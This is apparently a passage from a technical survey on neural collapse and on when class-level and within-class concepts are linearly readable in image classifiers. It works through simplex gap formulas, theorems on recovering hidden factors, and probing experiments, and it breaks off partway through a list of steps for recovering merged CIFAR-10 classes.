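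The shape in NC2 is a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. The cosine of the angle between any two centred means is $-1/(K-1)$. The angles cannot all be wider than this. If $K$ unit vectors have pairwise cosines all equal to $c$, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)c$, which cannot be negative, so $c$ is at least $-1/(K-1)$.

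Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models from three network families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits (MNIST) to ImageNet. For each combination of network and dataset, they analysed the model with the lowest final test error. Training lasted 300 passes through the data for ImageNet and 350 for the other datasets. At intervals they ran the training images through the network and measured the spread in the lengths and angles of the class means, the distance between the means and the weight vectors, and the variation within classes. These measures fell during training and kept falling after accuracy on the training images had passed 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet. NC4 was the only property they checked on test images, by counting how often the network's prediction differed from the class with the nearest training mean.

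Their measure of NC1, which later studies also use, is

$$m = \frac{1}{K}\, \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of examples around their class means, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around their average. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which works like division but ignores directions in which the class means don't differ. If the examples in each class all sit at a single point, $m$ is zero.

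In a simplex, all classes are equally far apart. Tigers are as far from zebras as from fire engines, so concepts that cover the same number of classes are equally easy to separate.

### The gap between two groups of classes

For a simplex, we can calculate exactly how far apart the two groups are. If we subtract the average of the class means from each mean and scale the results to length 1, the dot product of any two different centred means is $-1/(K-1)$.

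Suppose a concept covers $s$ of the $K$ classes, and let $v$ be the sum of their centred means. The dot product of $v$ with the mean of a class that has the concept is

$$1 - \frac{s-1}{K-1} = \frac{K-s}{K-1}$$

With the mean of any other class, it is $-s/(K-1)$. All the classes with the concept therefore have one score and all the others have another, and the two scores differ by $K/(K-1)$. To turn this difference into a distance, we divide by the length of $v$, which is $\sqrt{s(K-s)/(K-1)}$. The result is

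$$\text{gap} = \frac{K}{\sqrt{(K-1)\, s\, (K-s)}}$$

This is the distance between the convex hulls of the two groups of means. The hulls are at least this far apart because the scores separate them by this distance in the direction of $v$, and at most this far apart because the averages of the two groups are this distance from each other.

Under NC3, $v$ is also proportional to the sum of the final layer's weight vectors for the classes with the concept. Adding the tiger and zebra logits therefore gives a linear score for stripes, and a suitable threshold on that score separates the classes with stripes from those without, even without a trained probe.

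With four animal classes, the gap is 1.33 if the concept covers one class and 1.15 if it covers two. With 200 classes, as in CUB, the gap is about 1.005 if the concept covers one species but only 0.142 if it covers 100.

| Classes | Classes with the concept | Gap | Largest safe distance from the class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
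| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.005 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.142 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.063 | 0.032 |

The formula gives the same gap for $s$ classes as for $K - s$, so a concept shared by all but a few classes is as easy to separate as one shared by only a few. The gap is narrowest, at $2/\sqrt{K-1}$, when the concept covers half the classes. Concepts such as "has a striped wing" or "has a dark bill", which may cover dozens of bird species, are therefore at more risk of not being linearly separable than "is a cardinal".

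### How much spread a concept tolerates

The last column of the table comes from the fact that a concept is linearly separable if every example lies within a distance $r$ of its class mean and $2r$ is smaller than the gap. The hyperplane halfway across the gap is at least half the gap away from every class mean, so every example lies on the same side as its class mean. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) gives a more general version, in which separating balls is equivalent to separating their centres with a margin that grows with the balls' radius.

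Good classification doesn't guarantee this condition. With 200 collapsed classes, any two class means are about 1.42 apart, so a representation has to move at least 0.71 from its class mean before the network predicts a different species. The hyperplane for a concept shared by a hundred species is only 0.071 from that mean. The first distance is $\sqrt{K/2}$ times the second, which is 10 times for 200 classes and about 22 times for 1,000. An example can therefore be on the wrong side of the concept hyperplane while the network still classifies it correctly by a wide margin.

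The condition can be compared with measurements of real networks. If the class means form an exact simplex, $m$ equals $(K-1)/K$ times the average squared distance of the examples from their class means, counting only the directions in which the class means differ. Movement in other directions doesn't matter here, because it runs parallel to the concept hyperplane. If all the examples were equally far from their means, the condition would hold whenever

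$$m < \frac{K}{4s(K-s)}$$

With ten classes, this limit is 0.28 for a concept that covers one class and 0.1 for one that covers five. With 200 classes, it is 0.25 for a concept that covers one class and 0.005 for one that covers 100.

These limits assume the worst case, in which examples stray directly towards the hyperplane. A probe may still work far beyond these limits if the spread is divided among many directions. Suppose the spread follows a normal distribution and is equal in every direction in which the class means differ. The hyperplane for a concept that covers half the classes is then about $1/\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations from each class mean. If $m$ is 0.1, fewer than one example in a thousand falls on the wrong side, and if $m$ is 1, about 16% do. With 1,000 classes and $m = 1$, the hyperplane for a single class is still nearly 16 standard deviations from the means, so it makes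 practically no errors. As in the worst case, concepts that cover many classes tolerate less spread.

### How far real training gets

The amount of collapse varies a lot between datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original 2020 experiments, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was about $10^{-4}$ for MNIST but more than 1 for ImageNet. The MNIST ratio is far below the limit for any concept about the ten digits, while the ImageNet ratio is above the limit for every concept, even one that covers a single class, so the tolerance condition does not guarantee that any ImageNet concept is separable. The original experiments also used only 600 images per ImageNet class and no data augmentation, the common practice of training on cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images. Augmentation adds within-class variation,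 so modern training has even more variation to collapse.

CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, is also difficult. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured collapse at every layer of three networks. On most of their datasets, the variation within classes fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off, but on CIFAR-100 they saw no significant fall over training. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, measured the effective rank of the class means, which counts the directions the means spread over and gives weak directions less weight. For a perfect simplex it is $K - 1$. Ordinary cross-entropy training reached 8.6 out of 9 on CIFAR-10, but only 57 out of 99 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 class means may still be affinely independent,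 but some of the directions separating them are weak, so concepts that rely on those directions have narrower gaps than the formula predicts. Losses that fix the length of the representations and weight vectors raised the CIFAR-100 figure to nearly 99.

The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, also matters. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,900 small image classifiers on three datasets of ten classes each. They found that collapse within realistic training times required weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and depended on how the optimizer applied it. Adam, which adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling it, often produced collapse. AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step, did not, even with much stronger decay.

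This failure matters less for concepts because the gap argument needs only NC1 and NC2, and AdamW failed mainly on NC3, the alignment between weight vectors and class means. In the AdamW run that came closest to satisfying NC3, $m$ was 0.01, well below the limit of 0.1 for a concept that covers five of ten classes, and the class means were as close to a simplex as under any other optimizer. In a more typical comparison, on pictures of clothing, $m$ was 0.05 with plain gradient descent and 0.20 with AdamW, which is above the limit for a five-class concept but below the limit for a single class. These comparisons are approximate, since none of the runs produced an exact simplex and an average is a poor guide to the most distant examples.

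Collapse also happens late in training, and most practitioners stop before it. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on four standard tasks with two or three classes, such as telling land birds from water birds or toxic comments from harmless ones. They found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps, or after more than three times as many. After an initial drop, $m$ stayed roughly constant. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such delays. It shows that the training loss and the variation within classes can converge on different time scales, so a low loss is poor evidence that the classes have collapsed.

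### Photographs the network has not seen

A probe is useful only if it works on new inputs, so the spread of new examples matters more than the spread of the training examples. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared the two for several networks on five image datasets. They trained each network until it had no training errors and a loss close to zero. The training examples collapsed in many cases, but the test examples never did. The test examples remained substantially spread out even when the team measured each one from the nearest of $K$ cluster centres, regardless of its true class.

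They also trained networks on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger training sets led to less spread among the test examples but more among the training examples, at least by the time training stopped. Strong collapse on the training set can therefore mean that the network had little data, and it does not reliably predict how well a concept probe will do on new photographs.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* proves that the difference between the spread of training examples and that of the whole population shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples in the class. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that training leads to approximate collapse and a small test error if the classes are linearly separable in the raw input. Alain and Bengio's probe on raw images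 showed that photographs of animals are far from linearly separable.

Hill and colleagues found that $m$ on held-out examples was within a factor of ten of its value on the training set, but there was little collapse on either set, so little of it could be lost on new inputs. A realistic network has moderate spread on new inputs. Class-determined concepts that cover a few classes remain linearly separable in such a network, but the separability of those that cover many depends on the direction of the spread.

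### Concepts that collapse would erase

The argument covers only class-determined concepts. Tight classes are a disadvantage for within-class concepts. If every zebra photograph has the same representation, no probe, linear or not, can tell zebras facing left from ones facing right. At best, a probe can predict the most common direction for each class, which is correct half the time if each kind of animal faces left as often as right.

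Hui and colleagues illustrate this loss with ten kinds of image grouped into two classes, five kinds of "animals" and five of "objects". If a network trained on these two labels collapsed completely on new images, it would map each image to one of two points. A classifier using these points to recover the ten kinds could name only one kind per point, so with equal numbers of each kind it would be right at most 20% of the time. "Is a cat" would be a within-class concept for this network.

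A layer therefore cannot both provide the full guarantee of linear separability for concepts determined by class and retain information about concepts that vary within a class. In real networks, classes do not collapse exactly, and the remaining variation within each class preserves some finer distinctions.

### More classes than dimensions

The guarantee also fails if the number of classes exceeds the number of dimensions plus one. By Radon's theorem, at least one concept determined by class membership is then not linearly separable, even if every class shrinks to a point.

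Classes can still collapse in this situation, but into other shapes. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) studies which shapes minimise the loss when all representations and weight vectors have length 1 and the softmax is made very sharp. In two dimensions, the best arrangement is a regular polygon. For four classes this is a square, so the counterexample with the tiger and zebra at opposite corners is an optimal solution.

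If there are twice as many classes as dimensions, the best arrangement puts one class at each end of every axis. Each pair of opposite classes has its midpoint at the origin, so no hyperplane can separate a concept that includes both classes of one pair and neither class of another. Every other class-determined concept is separable. With four classes, this rules out one of the seven ways to divide them into two groups. With 20 classes in ten dimensions, only 58,536 of the 524,287 divisions, or about 11%, are separable, whereas all of them would be separable for 20 collapsed classes in 19 dimensions. Small shifts in the class means would make more divisions separable, but only with very narrow gaps.

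Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, show that when classes greatly outnumber dimensions, training with a sharp softmax tends to maximise the smallest distance between any class mean and the convex hull of all the others. They confirmed this in a ResNet-18 with its penultimate layer reduced to ten dimensions and trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. If that distance is above zero, a hyperplane can separate each class mean from all the rest, which an ordinary softmax classifier doesn't guarantee. The loss doesn't encourage the same separation for concepts that cover several classes. This limitation matters most for language models, which choose among far more words than they have dimensions.

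The positions in these arrangements are not all equally far apart, so it matters which class takes which position. Jiang and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, often end up close together, and that forcing a different assignment made the network worse. This should favor concepts that follow overall similarity, such as "is an animal", over arbitrary groupings. But it does not determine whether striped animals can be separated from plain ones. Suppose four classes sit at the corners of a square, with the tiger next to the lion and the zebra next to the cow. The tiger can then be opposite either the zebra or the cow, and a line can separate striped from plain only if the tiger is opposite the cow.

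## Theories that derive linear concepts from training

Neural collapse concerns where a network puts its classes, while another group of theories starts from the hidden factors behind each photograph, such as the animal's size or the pattern of its coat. Under idealised conditions, training on class labels alone makes the factors that influence the labels linearly readable. This result covers stripes only if "striped" is one of those factors. If stripes are a product of other factors, as in the square of animals, the same theorems do not guarantee that a linear probe can detect them, and can even imply that it fails.

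### Recovering hidden factors from class labels

Suppose each photograph $x$ comes from a list of $n$ numbers, its factors $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$, and that different factors always produce different photographs. Suppose also that the true probability of each label is a softmax of weighted sums of the factors:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_k^* \cdot f}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^* \cdot f}}$$

The true probability of "zebra" could be the share of annotators who would give the photograph that label. The network learns its own representation $h$ and weight vectors $w_k$ from photographs and labels, without access to the factors or the true weight vectors $w_k^*$.

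Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that a classifier can nevertheless recover the factors up to a linear transformation. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a version that specifies how much it recovers. Subtract the average true weight vector from each $w_k^*$, and let $q$ be the rank of the matrix with the results as its rows. This rank is the number of independent directions among the differences $w_i^* - w_j^*$. If the penultimate layer has at least $q$ dimensions, every global minimum of the expected cross-entropy satisfies

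$$h = Af + g(f)$$

Here $A$ is a fixed matrix of rank $q$, and $g(f)$ is a remainder that has no effect on the logits.

The proof relies on the log-ratio of two softmax probabilities. The expected cross-entropy is the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A network with at least $q$ dimensions can match the true probabilities exactly, so every global minimum does. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities must then be the same for the network as for the truth:

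$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot h = (w_i^* - w_j^*) \cdot f \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } j$$

The difference between any two of the network's logits is therefore a linear function of the factors. Solving these equations for the part of $h$ that affects the logits gives $Af$.

If $q = n$, each factor equals a weighted sum of the logits. A concept defined by a threshold on one factor, such as "taller than a metre", is then linearly separable, because the points where that factor's sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane.

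With $K$ classes, $q$ is at most $K - 1$, so a network that only tells cats from dogs has to recover just one weighted sum of the factors. The guarantee does not cover a factor that does not influence the label, such as which way a zebra faces, although that factor may appear in $g(f)$.

Other decoders may recover factors that a linear probe cannot. In simulations where the labels depended on only $q$ combinations of $n$ factors, Zhou and Klindt found that a linear decoder explained about $q/n$ of the variation in the factors. Because only a few factors were non-zero in any example, a decoder that searched for explanations with few non-zero factors recovered nearly all of the variation.

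### Stripes as a factor or as a product

We can apply the theorem to the square of animals by treating its two coordinates as the true factors and its four corners as the true weight vectors, which gives a rank of 2. In a network with a two-dimensional penultimate layer, $g(f)$ is zero, so the representation is a linear transformation of the square. The transformation can stretch or slant the square, but the tiger and zebra still have the same midpoint as the lion and cow, so no line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. The theorem therefore guarantees that the linear probe fails in this network. A network with more dimensions could store the product $f_1 f_2$ in $g(f)$, but doing so would not lower the loss.

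Now suppose that stripes are a third factor, $f_3$, which is positive for striped animals and negative for plain ones, and that the true weight vectors are the corners of the tetrahedron from the previous section. The rank is 3, and the network must recover $f_3$ linearly. Adding the tiger and zebra logits and subtracting the lion and cow logits gives $4f_3$.

The two cases make different predictions about ambiguous photographs. With two factors, the combination of logits that gave $4f_3$ is always zero, which means that

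$$p(\text{tiger})\,p(\text{zebra}) = p(\text{lion})\,p(\text{cow})$$

for every photograph. Consider a close-up that shows striped fur and nothing else. If the first two factors are zero and $f_3$ is 1, the three-factor model gives tiger and zebra a probability of 44% each and lion and cow 6% each. The two-factor model gives each animal 25%. Annotators would surely choose tiger or zebra more often than lion or cow, so the three-factor model seems closer to reality. More generally, the theorem gives a reason to expect linear directions for visible properties that people use as evidence for a class. It gives no such reason for arbitrary groupings of classes.

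### Low loss is not enough

Ordinary image datasets usually give each photograph one label, so they rarely record this kind of ambiguity. A network that classifies every photograph correctly can keep lowering its loss by lengthening its weight vectors. The loss approaches zero but never reaches a global minimum, so the theorem's conclusion does not apply exactly.

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can make almost identical predictions even when no linear transformation comes close to turning one's representations into the other's. If each input has only one label, both models can also have a cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. The proof applies when there are more classes than dimensions. They permute the classes' positions and weight vectors, then lengthen the weight vectors while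 leaving the representations fixed.

For example, swapping the zebra and the lion in the square makes stripes linearly separable and leaves the loss unchanged, but it changes which wrong animals the network assigns higher probabilities. With the original weight vectors, the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions is 0.18. Making the weight vectors five times longer reduces the divergence to about 0.0005. The predictions are then almost indistinguishable, but stripes are still linearly separable in only one of the networks.

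This ambiguity disappears if the classes form a simplex, because a linear transformation can then rearrange the corners in any way. Representations can still differ in how they arrange examples within a class. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between some networks trained on CIFAR-10 that performed similarly well, which they attribute to a mechanism like the one in their proof. On synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so training may favour some solutions more than the loss alone does.

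Reizinger and colleagues also assume in their theorem that the classes are equally common and spread out enough to reveal all the factors. If the examples of each class cluster very tightly, almost every label is certain. Differences between factor values within a class then change only the tiny probabilities of wrong classes, which barely affect the loss.

In experiments, Reizinger and colleagues recovered factors linearly from classifiers trained on a standard benchmark of images with known factors. They also decoded human-annotated properties of photographs from ImageNet classifiers. Linear readability thus extends beyond the theorem's exact conditions, although these results do not show that the theorem's mechanism produces it.

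Many image classifiers satisfy the condition on dimensions because they have more dimensions than classes. Zhou and Klindt show that with fewer than $q$ dimensions, the best representation is generally not linear in the factors. In simulations with $q = 8$, a nonlinear encoder achieved a lower loss than a linear one with two, four and six dimensions. With eight and ten dimensions, both encoders matched the true probabilities almost perfectly.

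### How concept directions form during training

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) solves exactly for the path that training takes in a simple network that learns about red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. A theorem about global minima does not describe this path. The paper's abstraction score $\alpha$ measures how closely the direction from circle to square for red shapes matches the same direction for blue shapes. It is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, calculated from the class means.

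The four class means can differ in three ways: by shape, by colour, and by an interaction that separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. The interaction has the same pattern as stripes in the square of animals. If $\nu$ is the variance along the interaction divided by the variance along shape, then

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}$$

In a flat square, $\nu = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. The same direction distinguishes squares from circles in both colors, but no hyperplane separates the groups defined by the interaction. In a regular tetrahedron, $\nu = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$. A hyperplane can then separate any grouping of the four classes, but the direction that distinguishes red squares from red circles does not distinguish blue squares from blue circles. Yang and colleagues call the interaction noise because it makes the shape direction less consistent, but a linear classifier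 for stripes depends on it.

#### The labels and the inputs

Their exact solution is for a network with one hidden layer, no nonlinear functions and a squared-error loss. They assume that the final layer is always optimal for the current representation. As training continues, the score approaches

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the same variance ratio for the inputs and the target outputs. If the network has one output for shape and another for colour, the targets contain no interaction. Then $\nu_y = 0$, and shape ends up with a perfectly consistent direction.

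An ordinary classifier instead has one output per class. The target for each example is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the four targets are equally far apart and $\nu_y = 1$. If $\nu_x = 0.25$, the formula gives a final score of only 0.33, and the interaction has half as much variance as shape. Labels for whole classes can therefore preserve a direction for a concept like stripes, but the direction for shape becomes less consistent. This linear network cannot create the interaction if it is absent from the inputs.

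If the product $\nu_x \nu_y$ is below 1 and the initial weights are very small, the score first rises almost to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value. The interaction is weak throughout that period, so a concept like stripes would become prominent late in training.

#### Depth and ReLU

With more layers, the final representation follows the geometry of the targets more closely. If $L$ is the number of hidden layers, and $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are the scores of the inputs and targets, then

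$$\operatorname{arctanh} \alpha_\infty = \frac{1}{L+1} \operatorname{arctanh} \alpha_x + \frac{L}{L+1} \operatorname{arctanh} \alpha_y$$

For example, if the inputs score 0.2 and the targets 0.8, the final score is 0.57 with one hidden layer and 0.77 with nine. Depth makes the shape direction more consistent only if the targets score higher than the inputs. The targets of an ordinary four-class classifier score 0, so in this model depth lowers a positive score towards 0.

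Yang and colleagues then added nonlinear functions to a very wide network with one hidden layer. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they proved that the score after the function equals the score before it multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. ReLU can therefore reduce a positive score but never increase it, so it increases the interaction relative to shape.

This can help with stripes in the square of animals. One ReLU unit can compute $\max(0, h_1 + h_2)$, which is 2 for the tiger and 0 for the others. Another can compute $\max(0, -h_1 - h_2)$, which is 2 for the zebra and 0 for the others. Their sum is 2 for the striped animals and 0 for the plain ones, so a linear probe on the units' outputs can detect stripes even though a linear probe on $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot.

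ReLU also makes the final pre-ReLU score depend less on the targets and more on the inputs than in the linear network. Even with no interaction in the targets, the shape direction becomes perfectly consistent only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1.

#### Tests on larger networks

The predictions about depth held in small convolutional networks trained on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. The final score rose as Yang and colleagues increased the number of residual blocks from two to eight, and in the eight-block network it was higher in later layers. But they trained these networks on targets with a controlled amount of interaction, so the experiment does not show what happens with ordinary class labels.

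They also tested the effect of nonlinear functions on DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, and Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google. They replaced GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with a function that returns its input unchanged, one block at a time. In DINOv3, this raised the score for shape or left it the same in all 24 blocks.

The concepts for Gemma were 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, each represented by 80 pairs of words. Here the score was the average cosine between the differences for two word pairs. Removing the nonlinearity from the last block raised the score for every concept, and the average rose from 0.207 to 0.242. The average accuracy of linear probes on unseen word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell for only one concept, French to Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

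The effect is consistent but small. A cosine of about 0.2 is far from a single shared direction, although the probes were already highly accurate. These tests examine how a nonlinear function affects a trained network, so they don't test the equations for how training shapes its representations. Those equations assume squared error, balanced concepts and a highly symmetric arrangement of the data, and an ordinary cross-entropy classifier may not meet any of these conditions.

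### Generalising to new combinations

A concept direction is more useful if it still works when familiar properties occur in new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what representations must look like for this to happen. They take a frozen network and $k$ yes-or-no concepts, with one representation for each of the $2^k$ combinations. They train a linear probe for each concept on some combinations and test it on all of them.

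The theorem requires that the probes classify every combination correctly and that probes trained on different permitted sets of combinations give exactly the same probabilities. The permitted sets can be either all sets of $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations, slightly more than half, or all sets of $k + 1$ combinations that consist of one starting combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. For ten concepts, the two kinds of set contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

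If the probes meet these requirements, the representation of each combination $c$ must be a sum of one vector per concept:

$$h_c = u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{k,c_k}$$

Changing a concept from "no" to "yes" then always moves the representation by the same amount in the same direction. The directions for different concepts must also be at right angles. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that the probes generalise whenever representations have this form.

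The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on a logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, gradually turns a probe towards the hyperplane with the widest margin. Since probes trained on different sets must agree, every training example has to lie on the edge of that margin. Changing one concept therefore can't alter the score for another, which gives the constant shifts and right angles.

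For two concepts, the four representations must form a rectangle. The square of animals satisfies this if the concepts are its two coordinates. Suppose we train a probe for "cat" on the tiger, lion and zebra. The widest-margin boundary is the vertical axis, so the probe correctly classifies the unseen cow as "not a cat". If the animals instead form a regular tetrahedron, the cow is equally far from the other three, two of which are cats, and the same procedure wrongly classifies it as a cat.

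The arrangement produced by neural collapse therefore lets a probe separate any grouping of the classes it was trained on, but the probe may fail on other classes. A rectangular arrangement lets the "cat" probe generalise but makes stripes linearly inseparable. Likewise, with more concepts, if the theorem's requirements hold, no linear probe can read a concept that depends on whether two of the others have the same value.

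We could include stripes as a third concept, but the theorem would then require representations for all eight combinations, including tigers without stripes and lions with them. The concepts don't have to be statistically independent, but every combination must exist. A class-determined concept violates this condition when the class is also one of the concepts, because a class defined as striped has no members without stripes.

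Uselis and colleagues measured how closely existing networks match the predicted structure. They studied CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. The test images varied systematically in properties such as shape, size, position and colour. They restricted the representations to the directions that linear probes used, rescaled these directions so that none dominated, and then modelled each representation as a sum of vectors, one for each of the image's concept values. These sums explained 40–60% of the variance, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline.

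The directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles to each other. Their average similarity was 0.09–0.12, where 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. The similarity between directions for the same concept was about 0.54. Real networks therefore have part of the predicted structure, but much of the variation does not fit a simple sum.

Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. Accuracy was higher for networks that fitted the sum better, as measured by the share of variance explained, on all three datasets in this comparison. This correlation does not establish that the linear structure caused the better generalisation, since a network that is better overall could score higher on both measures.

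The results also give limited evidence about ordinary classifiers. Captions often mention several properties of an image, whereas a class label gives only one name. A classifier can reach a low loss even if probes on its representations fail to generalise to new combinations of properties, so its training need not produce the structure that the theorem requires.

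## Experiments that change the training labels or the loss

The theory so far allows a network to keep or lose a within-class concept, because the loss has no term for it. In experiments since 2020, researchers have controlled the training labels or the loss, then probed the trained network for something the labels leave out. Within-class concepts usually stay partly readable, but training on other labels often makes them harder to read than in an untrained network. Losses that pull each class more tightly together tend to make them even harder to read.

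### Training on one feature and probing for the others

For *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built the Trifeature dataset, in which each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at varying positions and angles. They trained networks to name one feature while the other two varied independently of it. A network trained on shape therefore saw triangles in every training colour, which made colour a within-class concept. They held out three values of each feature, so each network chose between seven answers, and random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

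Each image in another dataset, Navon, shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. The networks chose among 23 letters, so random guessing would be correct 4.3% of the time.

After training, they froze each network and fitted softmax linear probes for every feature at several late layers. A softmax probe can score perfectly even if no single hyperplane separates red from all the other colours.

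Probes could decode much of this information before the network had been trained. In an untrained AlexNet, a convolutional design from 2012, probes on the last convolutional layer decoded colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. On the Navon images, probes at the same layer decoded both letters with more than 60% accuracy. Accuracy fell through the later fully connected layers but was still above chance at the penultimate layer. In an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25% just before the final pooling step, which averages over positions in the image, and slightly lower after it.

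Training raised accuracy for the target feature wherever there was room for improvement. It lowered accuracy for the other features, though they stayed above chance. In AlexNet, these other features were again most readable at the last convolutional layer and became less readable towards the output. Comparison with the untrained baseline shows that training a network on shape lowered its accuracy for colour. Without that baseline, the remaining above-chance accuracy could be mistaken for something the network had learned.

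A lack of space does not easily explain the loss. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed AlexNet's penultimate layer to 29 units for the seven Trifeature classes. Only six independent directions can affect the probabilities of seven classes, so colour could vary in the other 23 dimensions without changing any prediction. They did not test how the layer's width affects the result.

### Features that predict the same label

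A feature can predict the label perfectly and still become harder for a probe to decode. In another set of experiments, Hermann and Lampinen gave each shape its own colour in the training images, so a network could learn the labels from either feature. They fitted and tested the probes on images in which shape and colour varied independently, to keep the probes from scoring well just by recognising the class.

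Probes could read colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but they read shape much less accurately. At the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, they read shape less accurately than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, probes read shape better than texture. In each pair, the feature that was easier to read before training was also easier to read afterwards.

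They also trained networks on one feature while a second feature matched it only some of the time. The second feature generally stayed as readable as it was before training or became less so. The strength of the correlation made little difference until the features matched in 90% of cases, when the second feature became slightly more readable than before training.

Their final test used a concept with the same pattern as stripes in the square of animals. Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. One half of the list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could compute. The other half contained a hard feature, an exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on whether two of the numbers are the same or different. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the easy one matched it between 50% and 100%, depending on the dataset.

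When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard feature, although the hard one predicted the label more reliably. Linear probes at the last hidden layer could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, but could read the hard feature, an XOR, reliably only when the network was using it. Probes with a hidden layer of 64 units, trained on 2,048 examples, did little better, so the network had mostly lost the XOR rather than encoding it nonlinearly. This was a small network with only 256 training examples, but the result suggests that networks are more likely to lose a concept that depends on a combination of features than a simple one.

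*Representation biases* (2025) reviews later work on these preferences. Networks tend to learn simpler features first, and the features they learn first tend to take up more of the representation. Changing how common a feature is in the data can change this order and affect the representation in a similar way. Learning order does not fully explain the difference between linear and nonlinear features. All the natural ways to represent a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, but a nonlinear feature can be represented by several patterns that are not. An analysis that focuses on the largest differences between representations may therefore miss a feature that the network uses.

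### Ten classes merged into five

Another way to create a within-class concept is to merge two classes and train on the merged label. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows exactly what this removes from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{coarse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{intra-class}}$$

The formula holds because the probability of "dog" is the probability of the merged class multiplied by the probability of "dog" within that class. Suppose a network shown a photograph of an aeroplane assigns a probability of 0.6 to "aeroplane" and 0.3 to "dog". Its loss on the fine label is $-\ln 0.6$, or about 0.5. If the label is only "aeroplane or dog", the loss is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.1. The difference of about 0.4 comes from the network's uncertainty about which of the two classes is correct, and training on merged labels leaves this term out of the loss.

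Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after merging its ten classes into five: aeroplane and dog, car and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, and deer and truck. The network reached neural collapse by the usual measures, with five tight clusters in a nearly regular simplex. Complete collapse would have limited any probe to 50% accuracy on the original ten classes.

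They tested this with a procedure that recovers the original classes without using their labels:

1. Record the last-layer representations of the training images.
2. Within each merged class, reduce the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a nonlinear method that tries to keep close neighbours together.
3. Split each merged class into two clusters with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres, and use the ten clusters as new labels.
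4. Train a linear probe on the full representations to predict these labels, and test it on new images from the original ten classes.

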